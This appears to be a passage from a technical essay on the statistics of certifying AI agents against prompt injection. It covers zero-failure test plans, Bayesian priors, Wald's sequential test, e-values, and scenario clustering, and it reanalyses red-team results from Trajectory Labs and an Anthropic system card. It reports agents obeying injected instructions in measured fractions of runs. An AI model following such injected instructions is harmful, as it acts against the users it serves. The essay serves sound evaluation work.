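Aviation faced the same problem. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The paper also considered fixing bugs found in testing and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would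 have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli also reject the shortcut of testing components separately and assuming they fail independently, which is tempting for agents with several layers of defence. Suppose a model obeys 1% of injections and a separately tested classifier misses 1% of them. If the two fail independently, only 0.01% of injections get past both, and the vendor can support that figure with two 299-run tests instead of 29,956 runs of the whole system. But if they fail on the same injections, the combined rate is 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 separately written versions of a program received a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High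 Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), is that some inputs are hard for everybody. An injection that looks like a legitimate instruction to the model may well look legitimate to the classifier too, so only a test of the complete system can show how often both miss it.

Littlewood and Strigini also have a simple way to express how little a clean record says about the future. Someone who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure should put the chance of another $t$ hours without one at

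$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

For $t = t_0$ this is one half. Counting runs instead of hours and starting from a uniform prior gives nearly the same answer, so after 720 clean runs, the probability that the next 720 will all be clean is about one half. To expect a million clean hours after testing for a thousand, an observer would essentially have to believe before the test that the million hours would be clean.

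Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can show depends on how much failure-free testing the tester can do, and that faster computers had already moved it. They reject some later writers' reading of these papers as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They add that in very long tests, the reliability of the test harness and the grader is a greater source of doubt than the number of runs. That describes agents fairly well, since a vendor can complete 29,956 runs far more easily than an aircraft maker can wait 114 years.

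### Evidence from before the test

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) accept that road tests alone cannot show that a self-driving car is safe enough, because the car would have to drive infeasibly far. But they object that earlier analyses ignored everything people knew about the car before it went on the road. A prior can include that knowledge, but a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can defend that much detail.

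In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the parts of the prior that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses the prior least favorable to the system among those that fit. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the chance that a system will handle its next $m$ demands without a failure.

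Suppose a customer is 90% confident, before any testing, that an agent's failure rate is at most 0.01%, and specifies nothing more. In the worst case, the agent then has an 84% chance of completing 720 runs without a failure. If it does, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives at least a 91% chance that it will complete another 720 without one. That is much higher than the even chance that somebody with no prior knowledge would give it, but most of the 91% comes from the customer's prior confidence, and the test added seven percentage points.

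The result also depends on what the customer asks. If the question is whether the failure rate is at most 0.01%, the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many clean runs follow. The customer has not specified where the other 10% of the probability lies, and the worst prior puts it just above 0.01%, where an agent passes practically as often as one just below. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another.

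The argument then depends on where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini considered prior evidence in 1993 and thought it would help only modestly. If a developer's last $n$ products all met a standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. To reach 90%, a vendor would need eight earlier agents, each shown to have a failure rate below 0.01%. For conventional software, an assessor can also point to code that other people have analysed line by line, but a vendor has much less evidence of this kind for a language model. The Bayesian argument is sound, but for agents it mostly moves the burden of proof from the test to the prior.

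The same family of methods can account for doubts about whether runs are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) builds those doubts into the prior. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly change the conclusions.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

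Kaur approaches the problem by comparing two possible agents, one with an elevated failure rate $p_u$ and one with an acceptable rate $p_s$. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability for the elevated rate divided by its probability for the acceptable one. For $n$ clean runs it is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the agent has the elevated rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one.

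Passing the 299-run plan is weaker evidence than "95% confidence" suggests. An agent that follows injected instructions in 1% of runs passes 5% of the time, and one that follows them in 0.5% of runs passes 22% of the time. A pass therefore shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 4.5. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates should still see an 18% chance that the agent has the higher one.

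Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of each mistake. If deploying an unsafe agent costs $L$ times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one, deployment makes sense once the odds that the agent is unsafe have fallen to $1/L$. With prior odds of $O_0$, the clean result must therefore satisfy

$$\Lambda_0 \le \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

Kaur assumes that two possible failure rates are equally likely before testing and that an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay ($L = 100$). Justifying deployment then takes 915 clean runs if the rates are 0.5% and 1%, and 9,204 if they are 0.05% and 0.1%. The 720 clean runs in the Trajectory Labs test would justify deployment in the first case only if an unsafe release is at most 38 times as bad as a delay, and in the second only if it is at most 1.4 times as bad.

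Kaur also compares a result with no failures to one with a single failure. Doubling the agent's failure rate doubles the chance of a failure on any given run, so the likelihood ratio for one failure in $n$ runs is roughly twice $\Lambda_0$. For 720 runs, the odds shift as follows.

| Rates compared | No failures in 720 runs | One failure in 720 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 38 to 1 for the lower rate | 19 to 1 for the lower rate |
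| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.43 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.40 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.04 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.93 to 1 for the higher rate |

In the top row, one failure is evidence for the lower rate, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would have failed about seven times. In the bottom row, both agents would almost certainly have had no failures, so a clean result is barely informative, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. With 720 runs, the two results are equally informative when the elevated rate is about 0.096%, and below that rate one failure is more informative than a clean result.

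A single failure shifts the odds by at most a factor of two here, but only because Kaur chose failure rates that differ by a factor of two. One genuine failure would disprove the claim that an agent never fails.

Kaur calls the largest shift in the odds that a result can produce within a feasible budget the *evidential ceiling*. If 100,000 runs are the most anyone can make, even zero failures cannot halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for such rare failures people should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

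A better attack can also make a clean trial stronger evidence of safety. Suppose a complete attack campaign, counted as one trial, succeeds against 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the agent is safe rise by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean runs to shift the odds as far between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. But the tester has to know both the 90% and the 10%. Measuring the 90% requires a positive control, meaning an agent already known to be vulnerable, and Kaur writes that laboratories almost never report how often their attacks succeed against one. The 10% is even harder to measure because it requires an agent already known to be safe.

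## Testing run by run and stopping early

Under a fixed plan, the tester must finish every run, even when the outcome has long been clear. A tester who checks the results after each run can stop earlier, but the conclusion is valid only if the calculation accounts for the stopping rule.

### What an unplanned extension costs

If a tester switches from the 299-run plan to the 473-run plan after a failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the tester would also switch to the 628-run plan after a second failure, the agent gets a third chance to pass.

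| Runs | How the agent passes at this point | Probability at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | No failures | $0.99^{299}$ = 4.95% |
| 473 | One failure in the first 299 runs, none in the next 174 | $299 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{472}$ = 2.60% |
| 628 | Two failures in the first 473 runs, at least one of them in the first 299, and none in the next 155 | $96{,}577 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99^{626}$ = 1.79% |

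There are 96,577 ways to place the two failures in the last row. In total, the agent passes 9.3% of the time, almost twice the stated error rate. Each step looks legitimate, because the tester only adds data and applies a correct table to all the data so far.

The error grows with the number of times the tester checks the results. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, simulated 10,000 series of pass-or-fail results and computed an ordinary 95% interval at every sample size from 100 to 4,000. At least one interval missed the true rate in 41% to 43% of the series, depending on what that rate was. In about 12% of the series, two of the intervals didn't overlap. A tester who may stop at any of those sample sizes can report a wrong interval without knowing it.

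A tester can extend a test legitimately by planning the extensions and making each stage stricter. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) describes such stopping rules, which use Clopper-Pearson limits with a reduced error at every stage. With an error of 2.5% instead of 5% at each of three stages, the tester accepts after 368 runs with no failures, 555 with one or 720 with two, and rejects at the third failure. An agent with a 1% failure rate then passes 4.9% of the time. The first chance to accept comes 69 runs later than it would at 5%.

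### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that allows a decision after every run. The tester names an acceptable failure rate $p_0$ and an unacceptable one $p_1$, here 0.1% and 1%. After $n$ runs with $x$ failures, the evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the unacceptable rate and the acceptable one:

$$\ell_n = x \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

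With these two rates, each failure adds 2.303 to $\ell_n$ and each pass subtracts 0.00905, so it takes about 254 passes to cancel one failure. The tester keeps going until $\ell_n$ reaches one of two boundaries:

$$\text{accept if } \ell_n \le \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{reject if } \ell_n \ge \ln\frac{1-\alpha'}{\alpha}, \quad \alpha' = \beta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the intended chance of rejecting an agent at 0.1%, and $\beta$ is the intended chance of accepting one at 1%. If both are 5%, the boundaries are $-\ln 19$ and $+\ln 19$, or about ±2.944.

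The boundaries work because every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at least 19 times as probable at a 0.1% failure rate as at 1%. Summed over all those sequences, the chance of acceptance at 1% is at most 1/19 of the chance at 0.1%, and so at most 5.3%. This limit holds however often the tester checks the results, because the rule already accounts for those checks.

In practice the tester can forget the logarithms and use a short table.

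| Failures so far | Reject if the latest failure came no later than | Accept at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (not possible) | run 326 |
| 1 | (not possible) | run 581 |
| 2 | run 185 | run 837 |
| 3 | run 440 | run 1,092 |

One failure is never enough to reject, even on the first run.

Wald also gave a formula for the average length of the test. For an agent with a 0.1% failure rate, $\ell_n$ should end at −2.944 in 95% of tests and at +2.944 in the rest, for an average of −2.650. It falls by an average of 0.00674 per run, so the test should take about 393 runs. The same calculation gives 188 runs for an agent with a 1% failure rate. But these figures assume that $\ell_n$ stops exactly on a boundary, and a single failure raises it by 2.303, often well past the upper boundary. An exact calculation over the possible sequences gives averages of 415 and 247 runs. The overshoot also reduces the chance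 of wrongly rejecting an agent with a 0.1% failure rate from the intended 5% to 2.3%. The chance of passing an agent with a 1% failure rate is 5.1%.

Run-by-run testing is usually compared with the fixed plan of 628 runs. This is slightly unfair because a tester using the fixed plan can also stop at the third failure. The next table accounts for this.

| True failure rate | Fixed plan, at most 2 failures in 628 | Three planned stages (368, 555, 720) | Wald's test |
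|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 624 runs on average, 97% pass | 435 runs, 97% pass | 415 runs, 98% pass |
| 0.39% | 528 runs, 55% pass | 470 runs, 53% pass | 531 runs, 56% pass |
| 1% | 294 runs, 5% pass | 289 runs, 5% pass | 247 runs, 5% pass |

Wald's test saves about a third of the runs for a good agent and a sixth for a bad one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates has a shorter average length when the failure rate is 0.1% or 1%. Their proof doesn't cover the rates in between. At a failure rate of 0.39%, $\ell_n$ doesn't drift up or down on average, so the test takes slightly longer than the fixed plan and is about equally likely to accept or reject the agent. About one test in seven is still running after 837 runs. The tester has in effect agreed to tolerate either verdict for rates between 0.1% and 1%, and acceptance doesn't show that the rate is near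 0.1%.

The three-stage plan does nearly as well and never needs more than 720 runs. It is probably the better choice for most injection tests, since it is easier to budget for and to explain to a customer.

If Trajectory Labs had run its scenarios in random order under Wald's rule, each of the Claude models would have passed after 326 clean runs instead of 720. Codex in Auto-review mode, which failed 5.83% of its runs, would have been rejected at its second failure, after about 34 runs on average. Stopping early works well for deciding whether an agent passes, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a bad agent fails. Two failures in 34 runs fit any rate from about 1% to 20%, while 42 in 720 narrow it to between 4% and 8%.

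### Evidence that stays valid whenever the tester stops

Wald's test requires the tester to stop only when the results cross one of its boundaries. In practice, a budget cut may end testing early, or someone may ask for another hundred runs. An *e-value* measures evidence in a way that remains valid in both cases.

An e-value is easiest to understand as a bettor's money. The bettor starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the agent's failure rate is 1% or more, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. If it is true, the chance that the bettor ever has 20 dollars or more is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. This is known as Ville's inequality. A tester who rejects the claim when the e-value reaches 20 can therefore check after every run and stop for any reason, and the chance of rejecting a true claim is still at most 5%. A running record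 of e-values like this is called an *e-process*.

A bet designed for agents with a 0.1% failure rate multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, about 1.009, after each pass and by 0.1 after each failure. The money reaches 20 after 332 runs without a failure, or after 587 runs with one failure. These numbers are close to Wald's 326 and 581 because the bet is the inverse of his likelihood ratio, with a slightly stricter threshold. The bet has no lower boundary at which the tester has to give up.

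The zero-failure plan is an extreme bet of this kind. It multiplies the money by 1/0.99 after each pass, so the money reaches 20 at run 299. The first failure loses all of it, so a tester can't rescue a failed 299-run plan by adding runs. The 0.1% bet keeps a tenth of its money after a failure, but with no failures it needs 33 more runs than the zero-failure plan to reach 20.

To get an upper bound instead of a verdict, the tester bets separately against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates whose bets have not reached 20. The result is a *confidence sequence*, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) defines as a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. In a 95% confidence sequence, that probability is 95% for the whole series, so the guarantee holds wherever the tester stops. An ordinary 95% interval gives the same probability only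 for each sample size taken separately.

Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling developed the idea in the 1960s, and Pace and Salvan give a short proof for Robbins' version. The tester first chooses a weight function $\pi$, which spreads a total weight of one over the possible failure rates. A rate $p$ stays in the interval if the results are at least 5% as probable under $p$ as they are on average under the weights. For no failures in $n$ runs and equal weights, that average is $1/(n+1)$, so the condition is

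$$(1-p)^n \ge \frac{0.05}{n+1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{n+1}\right)^{1/n}$$

After 720 clean runs, the upper limit is 1.32%, more than three times the 0.415% for a tester who fixes the number of runs in advance. To get the limit below 1%, the tester needs 984 clean runs instead of 299.

Much of this penalty comes from the weights, but Pace and Salvan stress that the guarantee holds for any weights that are positive everywhere. The weights therefore work differently from a prior in a Bayesian analysis. If a tester chooses them expecting a low failure rate and is wrong, the interval gets wider but its error rate stays below 5%.

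| Upper limit after 720 clean runs | |
|---|---|
| Number of runs fixed in advance | 0.415% |
| Confidence sequence, weights Beta(1, 999), centred on 0.1% | 0.49% |
| Confidence sequence, equal weights, upper limit only | 0.62% |
| Confidence sequence, weights Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.95% |
| Confidence sequence, equal weights | 1.32% |

The "upper limit only" row uses a truncated weighting of the kind described in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), which allocates none of the permitted error to a lower limit. With weights centred on 0.1%, allowing the tester to stop at any time widens the interval by less than a fifth. The same weights would give a much wider interval for an agent like Codex that failed 42 times. The tester has to choose the weights before seeing any results, because choosing them afterwards to get a more favourable interval is another form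 of the original mistake.

Some formulas for confidence sequences are useless for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops testing a model when its observed violation rate, plus or minus a margin, is clearly on one side of a limit. The margin depends only on the number of samples:

$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\log_2(2n)/\delta)}{2n}}$$

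where $\delta$ is the permitted error. For 720 clean runs and $\delta = 0.05$ this gives an upper limit of 6.5%, and the tester would need about 32,300 clean runs to certify a rate below 1%. The formula makes the same allowance for noise at every failure rate, although results near zero vary far less than results near 50%.

Researchers have begun to use these tools to audit AI systems. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds e-processes for an auditor who chooses each new test case after seeing the earlier results. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes when the tester picks the most informative examples to label. It assumes that each example has one fixed score throughout the evaluation, so it would need some adaptation for an agent that can pass a scenario on one run and fail it on another. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential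 Binary Models* (2026) comes closest to the problem here. Its tester declares a rate "practically zero" once the upper limit of a confidence sequence falls below a chosen tolerance, and the chance of ever making a false declaration is at most the permitted error. With equal weights and a tolerance of 0.1%, this declaration would take about 12,400 clean runs.

### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies sequential testing to agents. The software checks whether an agent has got worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. It compares a Wilson interval for the agent's pass rate with a required threshold. The agent passes if the whole interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". With a threshold of 85%, the verdict for an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass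 after 200.

The third verdict, "inconclusive", is better than forcing a yes or no from too few runs. But it also encourages testers to extend the test, and the software reports how many more trials they need. Adding those runs to the old ones and recomputing the same Wilson interval is again an unplanned extension. The software offers Wald's test as a separate method for testing in stages.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and code generation), at a total cost of $227. In the comparison of methods, Wald's test stopped after 22 trials, 78% fewer than the 100 in the fixed plan. Every agent passed every trial, so each run of Wald's test ended in acceptance as early as the test allowed. The saving is smaller for an agent close to the threshold. Bhardwaj's worked example tests a 90% pass rate against 80% and reports average lengths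 of 52 and 34 runs, but Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the tests' errors. Bhardwaj reports a detection power of zero for both the fixed plan and Wald's test because no agent's pass rate fell, leaving nothing to detect. The software's "behavioral fingerprints", which compare features such as tool use and output length, did detect changes in style, but these don't count as failures.

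The trials measured whether agents completed ordinary tasks. Bhardwaj says the study did not evaluate adversarial settings, so the 78% doesn't apply to prompt injection. If an agent never fails, the test of a 0.1% failure rate against a 1% rate stops after 326 runs instead of 628, which is 48% fewer.

### Sampling until the estimate settles

Some testers use a looser rule and stop when the estimated failure rate no longer changes much. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran the same safety prompts repeatedly on four models and found that the estimates stabilised after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Broadwater suggests that testers could add samples only until the estimates stabilise. The main experiments used fixed numbers of samples, up to 100 per prompt, so they did not test this rule.

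Every running average settles down, whether or not it is close to the truth. After 100 runs, one more result can move the estimate by at most one percentage point, because it is one result among 101. When failures are rare, the estimate may never move at all. An agent that fails a scenario 1% of the time has a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure. Its estimated failure rate will then have stayed at 0% from the first run, while the upper bound is still 5.8%.

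The rule does less harm when failures are common or when the tester needs only an average over many prompts. Broadwater's 90 prompts, sampled 100 times each, give 9,000 results per model. One model gave harmful answers 1.3% of the time and another 5.4%. These results are enough to show which model is worse, but they don't justify claiming that a particular prompt is safe after 50 samples.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a more careful version. Its program, optstop, stops testing when a Bayesian interval for the score is narrow enough, by default 5 percentage points wide. As a fallback, it also stops when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. In nine test settings, this cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials and hardly changed the scores.

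Pilditch adds a safeguard for rare events. When the estimated score is below 1%, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether it is narrow enough to stop. In a simulation with an observed success rate of 0.65% over the full data, the program stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% without the safeguard, and after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8% with it. But that simulation applied the safeguard to any score below 10%, not the default 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it at the default.

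The safeguard works only for scores near zero. If a tester records a resisted injection as 1 and a failure as 0, a good agent will score near 100%, and the program will stop early in a case where rare failures matter. Recording successful attacks as 1 avoids this. Even then, an interval one percentage point wide is too wide to support a claim that the attack success rate is 0.1%.

Pilditch defends stopping early on the grounds that a Bayesian posterior depends on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping. This is correct, but the guarantee it gives is about accepted agents as a group. If the tester's prior describes the agents that come in for testing, at least 95% of the agents accepted at a 95% posterior probability are below the limit, even with unplanned extensions. An individual agent at exactly 1% still passes the extended test 9.3% of the time. The group guarantee may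 be enough for a company choosing among many agents, but a customer who doesn't share the company's prior needs a limit on how often an agent at exactly 1% passes. Pilditch's intervals also depend on the model behind them. In simulations with moderate differences between test items, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

### When stopping early doesn't help

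Sequential testing saves little time if the tester can run everything at once. With 628 copies of the environment running in parallel, all the results arrive together, so a rule that would have stopped the test at run 326 saves no runs. Checking after each batch is a reasonable compromise, and the three-stage plan already works this way. Saving runs may also not be worth the trouble if writing and checking scenarios takes far more work than running them.

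The order of the runs matters when several runs share a scenario. Suppose a tester had run the 72 Trajectory Labs scenarios one after another, ten times each. Wald's test would accept the agent after 326 clean runs, partway through the 33rd scenario, without having tried the other 39. An agent that always failed one of those 39 would pass despite an average failure rate of 1.4%. Shuffling all 720 planned runs beforehand largely prevents this. Pilditch also recommends shuffling, and notes that it is off by default in the evaluation framework that optstop works with. Even after shuffling, the calculated error rates apply only to the scenarios in the test.

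A change of model during the test is more serious. Suppose an agent completes 300 runs without a failure and the vendor then ships an update that raises its failure rate to 2%. The new version needs only 26 more clean runs to pass Wald's test, and it has a 59% chance of completing them. An e-value has the same weakness, because reaching 20 is evidence against a failure rate of at least 1% throughout the test, and the rate was below 1% for the first 300 runs. The tester has to record the version with every run and restart the test when the version changes.

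AgentAssay has an optional "warm start" that carries over evidence from earlier tests. Bhardwaj says the error rates hold only if the earlier results come from the same version or one with nearly the same pass rate. Otherwise, carrying over evidence of $h$ on the log-likelihood scale can multiply the false-alarm rate by up to $e^h$. Injection resistance is usually retested because of an update, so using a warm start means assuming much of what the new test is meant to check.

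## Why many runs of a few scenarios count for less

The upper bound of 0.415% for the 720 clean runs applies to the average failure rate over the 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs used. Most readers care about other scenarios of the same kind, and for those, the ten runs of each scenario are largely redundant. Once an agent has ignored a hidden comment in a vendor checklist, nine more runs show how consistently it ignores that comment, but they give almost no evidence about whether it would ignore an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation.

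### Variation between scenarios and within them

Suppose an agent fails half the time in one of every ten scenarios and never fails in the others, so its average failure rate is 5%. A tester who picks ten scenarios at random has a 35% chance of picking none where the agent fails. If that happens, the tester will see no failures, no matter how many times they run each scenario.

Let $\mu$ be the average failure rate over all scenarios of the kind, $\sigma_B^2$ the variance of the rates $p_i$ between scenarios, and $\sigma_W^2$ the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is the coin-toss noise within a scenario. If the tester samples $M$ scenarios and runs each $m$ times, the variance of the measured failure rate is

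$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{Mm}$$

Extra runs of the same scenarios increase $m$, which appears only in the second term. In the example, $\sigma_B^2$ is 0.0225 and $\sigma_W^2$ is 0.025. Ten runs of each of ten scenarios give a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. A thousand runs of each reduce it only to 4.7. Running a hundred scenarios once each reduces it to 2.2, with the same total of 100 runs as the first design.

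The first term disappears if the tester cares only about the scenarios in the test. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, multiplies the between-item term by $1 - M/N_0$, where $M$ is the number of items run and $N_0$ is the number in the whole benchmark. This factor is zero when the tester runs every item.

### Design effect and effective sample size

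The *intra-cluster correlation* $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The value of $\rho$ is 0 if every scenario has the same failure rate, and 1 if every scenario either always fails or never does. After one failure, the next run of the same scenario fails with probability $\mu + \rho(1-\mu)$. When failures are rare, this is nearly $\rho$, so $\rho$ is roughly how often an injection that worked once will work again.

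With $\rho$, the variance above becomes the variance for independent runs multiplied by the *design effect*:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Mm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The *effective sample size* $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent runs that would estimate the average as well as the actual runs do. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.47, so the design effect for ten runs per scenario is 5.3, and the 100 runs are equivalent to 19 independent ones. Even a low correlation can reduce the effective sample size substantially when clusters are large. Kaur gives the case of 25 prompts per cluster and a $\rho$ of 0.1, where the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts.

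$n_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds $M/\rho$, however many times the tester repeats each scenario. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for language models on a coding benchmark. At 0.59, repeated runs of 72 tasks count for at most 122 independent runs, and at 0.95 for at most 76. The tasks were ordinary programming problems, so these correlations may not apply to injections.

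### What 0 in 720 says about similar scenarios

The tester can avoid this problem by counting scenarios instead of runs. If a scenario counts as failed when any of its ten runs fails, Claude Code in auto mode failed 0 of 72 scenarios. The exact one-sided bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/72}$, or 4.08%, about ten times the bound from counting runs.

This bound applies to the scenario-level rate, the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten runs would fail. It also applies to the average failure rate per run, $\mu$, whatever $\rho$ is. A scenario with failure rate $p$ passes all ten runs with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, which is never more than $1-p$, so the chance that 72 randomly chosen scenarios all pass is at most $(1-\mu)^{72}$. The average can be as high as 4.08% only if the agent always fails in some scenarios and never fails in the rest. If all scenarios have the same failure rate,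 the bound is 0.415%. In every other case, it lies between these two values.

To calculate the cases in between, the tester needs a model of how failure rates differ. The *beta-binomial model* assumes that each scenario's rate comes from a Beta$(a, b)$ distribution. In the Bayesian intervals earlier, that distribution described a tester's beliefs, while here it describes real differences between scenarios. The mean is $\mu = a/(a+b)$ and the correlation is $\rho = 1/(a+b+1)$. The chance of $x$ failures in $m$ runs of a scenario is

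$$P(x) = \binom{m}{x}\frac{B(a+x,\; b+m-x)}{B(a,b)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For a clean scenario this reduces to

$$P(0) = \prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

The tester picks a value of $\rho$ and finds the average rate that makes $P(0)^{72}$ equal 5%. The last column of the table shows the result of putting the effective sample size into the exact formula instead.

| Assumed $\rho$ | Effective sample size | Bound from the beta-binomial model | Bound from putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the exact formula |
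|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 378.9 | 0.59% | 0.79% |
| 0.3 | 194.6 | 0.96% | 1.53% |
| 0.6 | 112.5 | 1.71% | 2.63% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.08% | 4.08% |

Kaur warns against the shortcut in the last column because the Clopper-Pearson interval requires a whole number of independent trials, and 378.9 isn't one. Rounding doesn't fix the shortcut, because the design effect describes how much the number of failures varies, and much of that variation comes from weak scenarios that would fail several times in ten runs. The bound from a clean result depends only on whether such a scenario would fail at all. Here the shortcut errs on the cautious side by up to 60%, but a tester who wants caution can use the 4.08% bound, which needs no value for $\rho$. In the template, Kaur asks for both the exact interval on the raw counts and an interval from a model that includes the correlation.

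### Why a clean test can't settle the correlation

We can't estimate $\rho$ from a test without failures, because it is a ratio of two variances and both are zero in the data. The clustered standard errors that Miller derives for correlated questions are also zero. The 720 passes are consistent with an agent that fails equally rarely in every scenario or one that always fails in one scenario out of 200, so choosing any row of the table requires an assumption.

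Ten clean runs don't show that an agent reliably resists injection in a scenario, since an agent that fails 5% of the time still passes ten in a row 60% of the time. The clean result across all the tested scenarios is compatible with a 5% failure rate in 10% of similar scenarios, or a 1% rate in 43% of them. The average failure rate is about half a percent in both cases, but an attacker who can choose the scenario and try repeatedly has a much higher chance of success.

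Even the 4.08% bound assumes that the 72 scenarios are independent draws from some larger collection. Kaur points out that benchmark prompts usually come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. If the 72 scenarios were variations on 12 basic attacks, and the agent's resistance depended mainly on the basic attack, the cautious count would be 0 in 12 rather than 0 in 72, which raises the bound to 22%.

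### Estimating the correlation from tests with failures

A tester can take a value of $\rho$ from a similar test in which agents did fail. One example is the coding test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, where an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all.

With thinking on, 45 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or 0.56%. If every scenario had that failure rate, the chance that all 200 attempts at a given scenario would fail is $0.9944^{200}$, or about 32%, and we would expect the attacker to succeed in about 27 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 13, and a number that low would come up less than once in 100,000 tests if the rates were equal.

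Results for the older Claude Opus 4.8 varied even more across scenarios. With thinking on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. If that rate were the same in every scenario, the chance of a scenario surviving all 200 attempts would be about one in two million. Attacks would then be expected to succeed at least once in all 40 scenarios, but in 17 of them they never did.

| | Opus 5, thinking on | Opus 4.8, thinking on | Opus 4.8, thinking off |
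|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.56% | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Scenarios with a success, out of 40 | 13 | 23 | 38 |
| Expected number if all rates were equal | 27 | 40 | 40 |
| $\rho$ in a beta-binomial model fitted to both figures | 0.026 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Design effect for 200 attempts | 6 | 55 | 39 |
| Effective sample size, out of 8,000 | 1,300 | 145 | 200 |

For Opus 5, a correlation of only 0.026 within scenarios reduces the effective sample size by five sixths, because each scenario has 200 attempts. The fitted values are rough, since the card doesn't give the number of successes in each scenario. If the 45 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the 13 scenarios, the design effect would be about 2.5. If 33 of them came from a single scenario, it would be about 24. Publishing the number of successes for each of the 40 scenarios would remove this uncertainty.

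Anthropic's browser test is a better guide to the Trajectory Labs result because it also made ten attempts per scenario. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If every scenario had the same success rate, about 40 of the 129 would have had at least one success. Only 11 did, and attacks in those 11 worked 43% of the time on average. The beta-binomial fit gives a $\rho$ of about 0.6, but the estimate ranges from 0.36 to 0.84 depending on how the successes were spread over the 11 scenarios.

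With a $\rho$ of 0.6, the bound for 0 in 720 is 1.7%, and it runs from 1.1% to 2.8% across the range of estimates. For predicting how auto mode would do on similar scenarios, 1.7% is probably a fairer summary of the Trajectory Labs test than 0.42% or 4.1%. It rests on the guess that failures would cluster in auto mode as they do without safeguards. They would cluster more if a classifier caught most kinds of attack but always missed one kind.

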